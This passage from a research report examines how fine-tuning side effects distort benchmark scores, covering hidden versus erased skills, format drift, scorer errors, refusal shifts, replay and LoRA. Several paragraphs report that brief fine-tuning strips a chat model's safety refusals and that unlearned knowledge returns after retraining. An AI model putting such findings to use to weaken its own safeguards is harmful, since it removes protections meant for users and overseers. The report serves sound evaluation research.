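Palit and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 real facts, of which the model recalled 87%, and fine-tuned the model on new facts about either invented people or real products. The change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each acting along a single direction. They subtracted the largest component from each of 112 matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random component of the same size.

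| New facts and training step | Old facts recalled (%) | Largest component removed | Random component removed | New facts recalled (%) | Largest component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, step 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, step 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

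The edit brought back many of the old facts, and the random control brought back none. But subtracting the whole change would restore the original model, so subtracting part of it might simply undo some of the training. The fall in recall of the new facts makes this a serious possibility. Palit and colleagues therefore compared each edited model with the unedited model at an earlier training step, when it recalled as many new facts. For real products at step 400, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the earlier one 72%. The edit did more than undo training, but stopping earlier would have achieved 17 of the 24 percentage points that the edit restored.

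Recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on invented people but never during training on real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the study tested only one pretrained model. If the explanation is right, narrow fine-tuning could hide old knowledge indefinitely, because its examples usually have a lot in common.

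### Skills that disappear from the output first

The biography experiments track old facts while a model learns new ones. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to suppressing a target skill. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which, for example, each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

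The models soon almost stopped producing the missing expansions. But when the earlier part of a sequence contained them, a model could still use that part to predict what came next almost as well as possible. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model with 34 million weights that they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the 100th fine-tuning step, but until about that step it could still use a French passage to predict how an English sentence would begin. Such a model would fail a test of writing French but might do well on a test that only required reading it. A model with suppressed arithmetic could likewise stop writing correct sums but still use arithmetic on the way to an answer, which would mislead a manipulation test.

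The learning rate affects suppression and erasure differently. A steady push in one direction moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt after t steps at learning rate η. Random fluctuations partly cancel, so they move the weights only in proportion to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and to 1/η² for random drift. In the grammar experiments, the time until a model stopped producing the missing expansions scaled as 1/η, and the time until it lost its internal representation of them scaled as 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. Researchers often fine-tune gently to limit side effects, which makes them more likely to hide the target skill without erasing it.

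Fine-tuning does erase a skill if it goes on long enough. After 1,000 steps on English alone, the bilingual model needed almost as much training to relearn French as a model that had never seen French needed to learn it.

### The limits of recovery tests

When a score returns after brief retraining, the retraining may have revived the skill or taught it again. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training a chat model on ten examples cut its safety score, based on how often it resisted harmful requests, from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. This looks like a revival, though ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never refused anything.

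The natural control is a model that never had the skill. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used one in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They took small models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control that had never been trained on a story with a twist.

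| Retraining steps | Suppressed model, stories with a twist (%) | Control, stories with a twist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 |

The comparison at 30 or 300 steps suggests that the suppressed model kept some of the skill, but at 3,000 steps it would suggest that the model kept none. A recovery test therefore has to be short and report the control's score at the same step. The percentages are rough. All but one in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. Four of the six suppressed models also still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining, which left them little to recover. The models' prediction errors are better evidence. In the suppressed models, the error on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

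The control also has to match the model in everything except the skill. In Luo and colleagues' bilingual experiment, a model trained only on English learned French faster than an untrained network, presumably because the two languages share much of their structure. A researcher who used the untrained network as the control could mistake this head start for hidden knowledge of French. For a large language model, a proper control would require repeating the initial training without any arithmetic, which few researchers could afford.

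Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a cheaper design for facts. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Like Zheng and colleagues, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on others that nobody could work out from the first set. They then calculated

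recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

They tried three unlearning methods, one of which trained the model on wrong answers, much like the suppression of arithmetic in the opening example. For facts from the model's initial training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when the unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge.

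The 88% recovery rate is somewhat inflated, because the questions had four options and guessing would get a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the recovered score would be 52.8%. That is 27.8 points above chance, compared with 35 for the original model, so 79% of the above-chance performance would have been recovered and most of the knowledge would still have survived.

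The result was different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, including training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. To check that the retraining did not itself reveal the test answers, they also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the test set. Facts that a model learned late may therefore be much easier to erase than facts from its initial training, though this was a single dataset.

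Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. As Deeb and Roger point out, if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some of them wouldn't reveal the rest. Slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill is gone either. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, an untrained network learned the lowest-level rules in very few steps. The fine-tuned model still represented those rules internally, but it took longer to start using them again because it first had to undo their suppression.

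Retraining on material that couldn't teach the skill also helps show whether it was erased or only hidden. *BLUR* (2025) retrained models on texts that varied in relevance to what they had supposedly unlearned. Scores on the unlearned material rose even when the text had little to do with it, and nonsense text in the style of "Lorem ipsum" slightly improved the answers. Such text can't have taught the models the missing facts. More relevant text raised scores further, but recovered knowledge is then harder to distinguish from new learning.

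Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model instead of retraining it. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) counts forgetting as spurious if the model's internal representations have changed by less than a set amount. This assumes that similar representations mean intact knowledge, and if they don't, the test can count lost knowledge as intact. The opposite error is also possible, because Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can fail to find knowledge that people can still extract with carefully written prompts.

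### From single facts to broad skills

The best of these recovery tests work because the facts are independent of one another, but problems that draw on the same skill are not. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where it would be hard to find one set of problems that taught a model nothing about another. Arithmetic poses the same difficulty here as it did for LeakScale, because a model retrained on some sums may relearn how to add from them.

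A skill such as reasoning can also be partly hidden and partly erased. Fine-tuning might leave a model's ability to simulate a process intact but unused, while erasing some of its ability to list every case. A single recovery rate would average the two. In Cheng and colleagues' account of strategy selection, a model stops choosing methods that it could still carry out. This would count as hiding, but their evidence doesn't include a recovery test.

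The experiments on skills rather than facts tested small models on narrow abilities such as counting letters, writing plot twists and following the rules of a grammar. When Luo and colleagues tried to suppress formatting habits in two programming models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they saw the same delay between suppression and erasure only in some cases. None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning hides or erases reasoning in a large model.

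The models that Lu and colleagues trained on theory of mind, whose GSM8K scores fell close to zero, would be a useful case to test. Researchers could retrain them on geography questions with written-out explanations, rather than on maths problems, which could teach them maths again. If their GSM8K scores recovered, most of their mathematical ability had probably survived. If the scores stayed near zero, the ability might be gone, or recovering it might take a different kind of retraining.

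## Changed answer formats and changed refusals

A researcher should read a model's answers before retraining it to see whether a lost skill comes back, because some answers may already be right and others may be refusals. In the formula score = w × f × k, refusals lower w and unreadable answers lower f, while k, the chance that a readable answer is correct, can stay the same.

### How a model learns the format before the task

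In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) showed how quickly fine-tuning can change a model's answer format. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on a single task called RTE, in which the model reads two sentences and answers "True" if one follows from the other and "False" if it doesn't. They then gave it unrelated tasks, with a worked example in each prompt showing the expected kind of answer. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

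The table shows some of the scores, including those for a remedy described below. CB is another test of whether one statement follows from another, TriviaQA and WebQuestions consist of factual questions, and XSum tests summarization.

| Task | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the training task) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
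| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| WebQuestions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| XSum | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |

Of the eight other tasks in the study, only the two with the same answer format as RTE avoided the collapse. In a manipulation test, if the benchmarks that should respond to the training share its answer format and the control benchmarks don't, format drift alone will produce a difference between them.

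Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned the format before it learned the task. To check, they shuffled the labels in RTE so that "True" and "False" were unrelated to the sentences. A model can learn the format from such data but not the task. They then compared the directions in which the real and the shuffled data would push the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was close to 1 at the start of fine-tuning and about 0.2 after 400 steps, when nearly all of the model's answers were "True" or "False".

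Splitting the training loss into two parts helps explain this result:

−log p(label) = −log [p(True) + p(False)] − log [p(label) / (p(True) + p(False))]

The first part measures how far the model is from using only the two permitted words. It doesn't depend on which label is correct, so shuffling the labels has no effect on it, and every example changes the weights in much the same direction. The second part depends on the content of the sentences. Its updates differ between examples and partly cancel until the model learns something that separates the true cases from the false ones. Once the model uses only the two permitted words, the first part is close to zero.

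Stopping training early therefore does not protect against format drift. A model trained only briefly on wrong sums may already reply to everything with a bare number, even though its arithmetic is as accurate as before.

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues trained in two stages. They first froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a short run of adjustable numbers placed in front of the input. A soft prompt can encode the format but not much else. They then froze the soft prompt, left it in place and trained the model's own weights. Since the prompt already made the model answer "True" or "False", the weights needed little change to produce that format. For tasks with a different format, they removed the prompt.

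The two-stage model did slightly better on RTE than the standard one and kept its scores on trivia and summarization. These results depended on the order of the stages. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the weights together, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.75. With a fixed random prompt, it was 0.83.

The protection was incomplete. With four worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 8.83 on English-to-German translation, the standard model 0.00 and the two-stage model 3.69. Wang and colleagues also used the method to train mT5 on English-to-French translation. Its score for translation into German rose from 3.97 to 15.52, but its XSum score fell from 6.41 to 1.49.

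The TriviaQA result shows that a model can learn RTE and still answer trivia questions. It doesn't quite show that the standard model still knew the answers, since the two models came from separate training runs. But when a model answers "True" to a question that asks for a name, its answer is almost no evidence about what it knows.

### Answers that the scorer misses

Newer models have subtler versions of the same problem. When the options were numbers, some of the code-trained models that Harmon and colleagues studied answered with a number instead of an option's letter. Others put the answer inside Python code. A scorer that accepts only letters would miss both. Harmon and colleagues warn that the forgetting they measured in these models depends heavily on how the scorer extracts answers.

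The prompt also affects the format of answers. They found that a model with extra initial training on code could answer a question about the US president and then add code. Showing it a few worked examples first reduced the problem. In the main experiments, models with only initial training received such examples to teach them the format, while the fine-tuned models did not. This is a sensible way to get readable answers from both, but some of the before-and-after comparisons therefore changed the prompt as well as the model.

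A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. Suppose the question is how many legs three spiders have, and the options are (A) 12, (B) 18, (C) 24 and (D) 30. A strict rule accepts only answers that consist of a single letter. A flexible rule takes the last option letter in the answer.

| Model's answer | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| C | correct | correct |
| Eight legs each, so the answer is C. | unreadable | correct |
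| 24 | unreadable | unreadable |
| It must be C, because D is too many. | unreadable | wrong |
| I can't tell whether it is A, B or C. | unreadable | correct |

The strict rule gives no credit for three answers that give the correct number of legs. The flexible rule credits one of them, misreads another and wrongly credits the last answer. A researcher can apply both rules to the same saved answers, before and after fine-tuning. If the strict score falls by 18 points and the flexible score by 3, most of the fall in the strict score probably comes from the change in format.

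### Scores too low to be ignorance

Some results allow a firmer conclusion because the scores are lower than guessing would produce. In the maths experiment by Huan and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on solutions written in thinking mode cut the HaluEval score from 35.7 to 2.3 and the CoQA score from 10.0 to 1.7. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which are statements made up by a language model. CoQA asks conversational questions about a passage.

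*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of these tests. One question asks which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is Highway 60, and the made-up alternative is Highway 70. The test shows the model one of the two at random and asks whether it contains a hallucination. The documentation for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, gives the expected output as YES or NO. Huan and colleagues used a different program and averaged accuracy over HaluEval's three tasks: question answering, dialogue and summaries.

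A model that guesses at random, always says yes, or always says no will score about 50% on such a test. To score 2.3% with readable answers, a model would have to identify the correct answer almost every time and then give the opposite one. Far more likely, the scorer found no yes or no in most of the model's answers.

The score even puts a limit on how many answers were readable. If a model gets at least half of its readable answers right, then

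share of readable answers ≤ 2 × score

The next table applies this to the models in the experiment and to Qwen3-14B, a finished model from the same family that can run with its thinking mode on or off.

| Model | HaluEval score | Most answers that could be readable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, before training | 35.7 | 71 |
| SFT, thinking | 2.3 | 5 |
| SFT, direct | 3.3 | 7 |
| RL | 40.7 | 81 |
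| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 5.5 | 11 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 70.7 | 100 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the low scores come from the format. Both rows describe the same weights, and so the same stored knowledge, yet the score changes by 65 points when thinking is switched on or off. The CoQA score also changes, from 2.6 with thinking on to 44.1 with thinking off.

Even the original model and the RL version scored below 50%, so the losses and gains in this table are weak evidence of how well the models recognise hallucinations.

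The resignation email from the same study shows how an answer can become unreadable. The prompt told the model to start by repeating the instructions, with nothing before them. The SFT version began with "Okay, so I need to write an email", repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens, and was still discussing the instructions when the printed answer broke off. A scorer looking for a yes or no would find little in such a response.

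Li and colleagues saw scores below chance in their own early tests. Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored only 6.68% on the question-answering task. They suggested that the made-up answers looked too much like the right ones, which could lower a model's score to chance, or 50%, but not to 7%.

For CoQA, the method of scoring suggests a similar explanation. Cheng and colleagues, who repeated the maths experiment, scored it by F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the stored one:

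F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the stored answer, and recall is the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the model's response. If the stored answer has two words and the model includes both in a 200-word response, recall is 1 and precision is 0.01, so F1 is about 0.02. A model that found every answer in the passage but gave each one in a 200-word response would score about 2% on CoQA.

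In their experiment, supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen's CoQA score from 11.8 to 1.6 and Gemma's from 52.3 to 1.6. Two such different models are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the same reading ability. On HaluEval, Qwen fell from 35.8 to 0.0 and Gemma from 61.2 to 0.0. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer on both benchmarks, so a tight length limit didn't cause these drops.

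Format probably explains some of the gains too. RL on maths raised Qwen's CoQA score from 11.8 to 53.6. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer questions briefly and stop, which the original Qwen had never learned to do, rather than from better reading. Harmon and colleagues noticed that models at that stage sometimes write further questions after answering, which would greatly lower an F1 score.

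These two benchmarks have a large effect on Huan and colleagues' averages for non-reasoning tasks, which cover only four benchmarks. The next table recomputes the average relative change without these two.

| Version | All four benchmarks (%) | Without HaluEval and CoQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | −65 | −41 |
| SFT, direct | −45 | −21 |
| RL | +52 | +5 |

SFT still did more harm than RL, but the apparent benefit of RL for non-reasoning tasks almost disappears.

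Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect on the format. Huan and colleagues also tested published models. LIMO-32B, trained on a small set of reasoning examples, scored 71.2 on HaluEval, compared with 77.5 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it started from. OpenThinker2-7B scored 0.1, compared with 64.6 for the smaller Qwen model it started from, while its MATH500 score rose from 72.8 to 88.4.

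### Scoring by likelihood

A third scoring method requires no written answer and instead takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, as in the cloze evaluation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. Every question gets an answer, so unreadable answers and refusals cannot lower the score.

Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, in this way. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed Qwen's HEAD-QA score (36.1 before and 36.4 after), but the fine-tuned model scored 0.0 on HaluEval and on a science benchmark, both of which required written answers. Gemma's HEAD-QA score fell from 39.2 to 34.3, so it may have lost some ability, but this drop was much smaller than its fall to zero on the same two written tests. The benchmarks cover different material, so the comparison is only suggestive. Scoring the same questions both ways would be a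 better test.

Likelihood scoring has its own drawbacks. It usually doesn't let the model work through a problem, so it suits factual questions better than multi-step maths. It also requires a list of options to compare, and a model may favour one option whatever the question.

Results from written tests illustrate that last problem. A further part of HaluEval contains 5,000 ChatGPT answers, of which human labellers judged 977 to contain hallucinations. A model that marked every answer as hallucinated would score 19.5%, and one that marked none would score 80.5%. In Li and colleagues' results, Vicuna scored 19.48% and two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 80.42% and 80.40%, so all three probably gave the same verdict nearly every time. The InstructGPT scores look much better than Vicuna's, but none of the three is evidence that a model can spot hallucinations.

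MC-TACO, the test of common sense about time, shows signs of the same problem. It gives several candidate answers to each question, and the model must judge which are plausible. In Huan and colleagues' full results, two published models both scored exactly 33.9, while Qwen3-14B in thinking mode and the direct SFT version both scored 66.1. The two scores add up to 100, as we would expect if about a third of the candidates are plausible, the first pair of models accepted every candidate and the second pair rejected every one.

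The large changes on MC-TACO may have little to do with common sense. The original model's 67.7 is close to the score for rejecting every answer, and the thinking version's 38.2 is closer to the score for accepting every answer. A switch in the default verdict would account for most of the 30-point fall. It could also explain why similar training raised the score from 50.0 to 66.7 in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which used likelihood scoring for this benchmark. Counting how often each model chose each verdict would show whether the default switched.

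### How refusals affect a score

A refusal to answer a maths problem contains no number, so an exact-match scorer marks it wrong, like a calculation error. On a safety benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, a refusal counts as correct. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse more often, it can therefore lower the model's maths score and raise its safety score.

Training a model to decline a whole subject can look just like removing the skill. Suppose a researcher wants to suppress chemistry and trains a model to turn down chemistry questions. Its score on a chemistry benchmark falls sharply, its history score stays the same, and the manipulation seems to have worked perfectly. If the test has four options and the model would get 80% of the questions right, declining 69% of them gives a score of

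(1 − 0.69) × 0.80 = 0.25

which is exactly what a model with no chemistry would get by guessing. If it declined every question it would score zero, which is too low for ignorance, as on HaluEval. Likelihood scoring would also expose the difference, because the refusing model would still give the right option the highest probability on most questions.

Refusals can mislead a manipulation test even though a refusing model has stopped using its chemistry knowledge, because the model may react to a question's topic rather than the skill the question requires. For example, a reading test might include a passage about acids that states every answer. A model that had lost its chemistry knowledge could still do well on it, but a model that declines anything about chemicals would fail, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the reading test measures chemistry.

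Fine-tuning can also change refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning data consisted entirely of maths problems, and their results include two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. On both, a classifier judges whether the model refused, and a higher score is better.

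| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 29.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, SFT | 3.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen, RL | 21.0 | 66.3 |
| Gemma, before training | 27.3 | 77.1 |
| Gemma, SFT | 6.2 | 48.9 |
| Gemma, RL | 25.6 | 75.9 |

All four fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals on both tests, and supervised fine-tuning again caused much larger falls than RL.

Format drift may account for part of these falls. The SFT models ran with thinking enabled, and on the safety benchmarks they could write only 4,096 tokens. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, its answer contains no refusal, but it may contain no help with the harmful request either. A low refusal score would then overstate how often the model complied. Checking this would require counting unfinished answers separately.

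Fine-tuning can just as easily make a model refuse more often. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten examples were enough to restore a chat model's refusals. A model that learns to refuse from so few examples might also start to turn down harmless questions, a problem researchers call over-refusal. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't detect this, because a model that refused everything would get full marks. The researcher also needs harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

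These shifts can affect scores even on benchmarks unrelated to safety. Suppose a model declines 20% of the questions on a biology test because they sound dangerous, and gets 70% of the rest right, for a score of 56%. Fine-tuning on maths then weakens its refusals, so that it declines only 5%. If its accuracy on the questions it answers stays at 70%, its score rises to 66.5%, and its performance in biology appears to depend on its ability in maths.

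Suppressing refusals to avoid the problem would introduce another side effect. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that suppressing refusals inside reasoning models typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by a relative 5% to 30%.

### Counting four kinds of answer

A single score combines refused, unreadable and wrong answers, though they have different causes. Separating them takes little extra work if the researcher keeps the models' answers:

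1. Save every answer in full and record whether it reached the length limit.
2. Identify the refusals first. Otherwise a flexible rule may turn "I can't tell whether it is A, B or C" into a correct answer.
3. Apply a strict rule to the remaining answers, then a flexible rule to those that the strict rule can't read. Choose both rules before looking at the fine-tuned model's answers, so that they don't favour either model.
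4. Mark the answers that the rules can read as correct or wrong, and count the rest as unreadable. Report separately how many of these were unfinished.
5. Have people who don't know which model wrote each answer check a sample from all four groups.

For the example at the start of the report, in which the score fell from 78% to 60%, the counts would look like this:

| | Refused (%) | Unreadable (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) |
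|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 1.0 | 19.4 | 77.6 |
| After | 10.0 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 59.7 |

The model gives fewer wrong answers after training than before. If its score had fallen because it lost arithmetic ability, we would expect more wrong answers.

The counts also limit what the model could have scored if it had answered every question readably. Before the training, its score would have been between 77.6% (if every missing answer were wrong) and 80.6% (if every one were right). After the training, it would have been between 59.7% and 83.2%. These ranges overlap, so the results are compatible with a large loss of skill, no loss or a small gain. The limits hold even if the model mostly declined the hard questions, which would distort an estimate based only on the questions it answered.

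The researcher can narrow the range by following individual questions. Harmon and colleagues counted the questions that went from right to wrong, and the four categories divide that group into questions that went from correct to refused, to unreadable, or to a readable wrong answer. Only the last kind is direct evidence that the model got worse at the problems, and on a multiple-choice test some of those will be questions the model first got right by guessing.

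Refused and unreadable answers can still be signs of a lost skill. A model that can no longer do a calculation may refuse by honestly saying that it doesn't know. After Kim and colleagues' broad cut, a model wrote a long string of calculations without reaching an answer. That output would be scored as unreadable, but the model had clearly lost more than the ability to format its answers.

Researchers can often distinguish a lost skill from a refusal or a changed answer format by giving the model a second attempt at the questions it didn't usably answer. If the model refused a harmless question, the researcher can ask for its best guess. If its answer to a multiple-choice question was unreadable, the researcher can add the words "The answer is" after the model's working and compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. The original and fine-tuned models should both get a second attempt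 under the same rules. If the fine-tuned model now chooses the right option about as often as the original did on the same questions, it had kept the skill. If it does no better than guessing, either the loss was probably real or the training suppressed the skill in a way that a change of prompt can't undo.

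## Replay, low-rank adapters and other ways to limit side effects

Several training methods try to prevent the side effects of fine-tuning, and a few repair them afterwards. Most were designed to teach a model a new skill while preserving its old ones. In a manipulation test, the method must also let the change in the target skill affect every benchmark that depends on that skill. Some methods that protect old scores very well block this effect.

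The damage matters only in proportion to the change in the target skill, since the error in the test is γ/α. Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning raises a model's arithmetic by 20 points and takes 6 points off its word-problem score through side effects. A gentler method raises arithmetic by 8 points and takes off 3. The gentler method does half the damage, but the errors are

−6/20 = −0.30
−3/8 = −0.375

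so it makes the test slightly worse. A fair comparison of two methods needs runs that changed the target skill by the same amount.

### Replay

Replay keeps the model practising old material while it learns the new. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much old material is enough. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains, including emails, legal documents and computer code. In each run, a share p of the fine-tuning data, from 0% to 5%, came from the original training data. The training therefore minimised

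(1 − p) × (error on new text) + p × (error on original text)

With p at just 1%, the models largely stopped forgetting the original text, and they learned the new text about as well as before. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the error on original text closely:

error after = error before + A·Dᵇ / ((1 + Bp)·N)ᵃ + E

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants that differ between domains. Replay has the same effect in this formula as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For a collection of maths problems, B is 9,135 and a is 0.74, so 1% replay divides the middle term by

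(1 + 91.35)^0.74 ≈ 28

For Wikipedia, B is 287 and a is 0.53, so the same calculation gives a factor of only 2. Wikipedia resembles the original training data, so there is less forgetting to prevent.

In one typical run, 1% was only about 600,000 tokens of original text. But the text has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues repeated a much smaller pool many times, the model began to memorise it and the protection weakened.

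These results concern how well small models predict web text. A model could predict web text as well as it did before fine-tuning and still answer every question with a bare number, so 1% replay may not prevent format drift or refusal shifts.

Few outsiders can replay a current model's original training data, because developers rarely publish it. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) used the model itself to generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued by writing a request, presumably similar to those in its training. They repeated this 100,000 times. Llama, GPT-4 and a large Qwen model each wrote three answers to every request and scored all nine, and Ding and Wang kept the highest-scoring answer. Their final training data was 83% replay and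 17% medical questions. They also ran the experiment with eight public datasets, two of which appear here, in place of the replay data.

| Replay data | MATH, hardest level | IFEval | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 23.34 | 80.99 | 39.00 |
| Model's own requests, best of nine answers | 23.29 | 81.93 | 39.21 |
| Model's own requests, one answer of its own | 23.11 | 81.31 | 38.81 |
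| Evol-Instruct (public) | 22.30 | 82.52 | 38.81 |
| GenQA (public) | 15.41 | 80.43 | 35.91 |

The model's scores barely fell when it was trained with the reconstructed data. But Ding and Wang report no run without replay, so it is hard to tell how much forgetting the data prevented. They trained for a single pass at a low learning rate, which may have done little harm even without replay. They also report no medical scores, so α is unknown.

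The most worrying result for a manipulation test is that the replay data itself changed benchmark scores. The medical questions were the same in every run, yet the MATH score varied by almost 8 points with the choice of replay data. IFEval rose above the original model's score with eight of the nine replay sets. Replay thus directly trains skills that the comparison benchmarks test. If a history quiz score stays level after arithmetic training with replay, the arithmetic training may have had no effect on history, or the replay may have taught enough history to make up for a loss. Replay answers from GPT-4 are a further problem because they can teach the model things it never knew.

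Replay can also restore the skill that the researcher wants to suppress. Ding and Wang's reconstructed requests include a lot of maths and programming. If a researcher used their mixture but replaced the medical questions with incorrect sums, and a tenth of the replay examples contained correct arithmetic, 17% of the data would train the model to add incorrectly and 8.3% would train it to add correctly. The model could fit both by adding incorrectly only when it sees a bare sum. GSM8K, which consists of word problems, would then wrongly seem not to depend on arithmetic. Filtering the maths out of the replay data would help, but arithmetic also appears in recipes, timetables and history questions.

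### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning can change all

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

of its numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. It trains only A and B, which contain

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

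numbers, or 0.4% as many. (Most versions also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.) The 8 is the adapter's rank. When an input x arrives, A reduces it to 8 numbers, and B turns those 8 numbers into a change in the output.

It is tempting to think that such a small addition must have a narrow effect, but the rank doesn't limit how many behaviours change. With a rank of 1, the change in the output is

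b × (a · x)

where a and b are single vectors. Suppose that a points in a direction that nearly all questions have in common, and that b makes the word "True" more likely. This adapter has the lowest rank possible, and it pushes the model towards "True" on every question. Something like this happened in Palit and colleagues' experiment on new facts, where removing a single component of rank 1 from each matrix's update brought back many of the old facts.

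The size of the update matters as well as its rank. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention with a low-rank change added. Their analysis suggests that forgetting sets in sharply once the change exceeds a certain size, and that it also depends on the number of layers in the network.

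In the best-known experiment on the subject, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming or maths, with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. These tests used likelihood scoring, so unreadable answers and refusals can't explain the drops in score.

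On programming questions, adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. The rank-64 adapter scored 50.9% on the three older tests after training, compared with 41.4% for full fine-tuning. An adapter of rank 256 was better still for a tester, because it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less.

Adapters had no such advantage on maths. After 16 passes through the maths questions, the rank-256 adapter scored 56.7% on the older tests and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%. When the researchers trained on billions of words of mathematical web text instead, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on GSM8K and the best adapter only 20.3%, with almost the same amount of forgetting. For the same gain in maths, full fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting.

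Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two methods at equal task performance. LoRA usually still forgot less, but with some learning rates and scaling factors it forgot more than full fine-tuning, although its accuracy on the new task was nearly identical.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found a likely cause. They split each weight matrix into components of different strengths, as Palit and colleagues did with the updates. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing components, while LoRA added strong new ones in directions unlike those of any existing component. They call these new components intruder dimensions. When they weakened them after training, the model predicted the kind of text it was originally trained on much better and lost very little on the new task. Intruder dimensions also built up when they trained a model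 on several tasks in a row, so a researcher who wants several interventions should start each from the original model.

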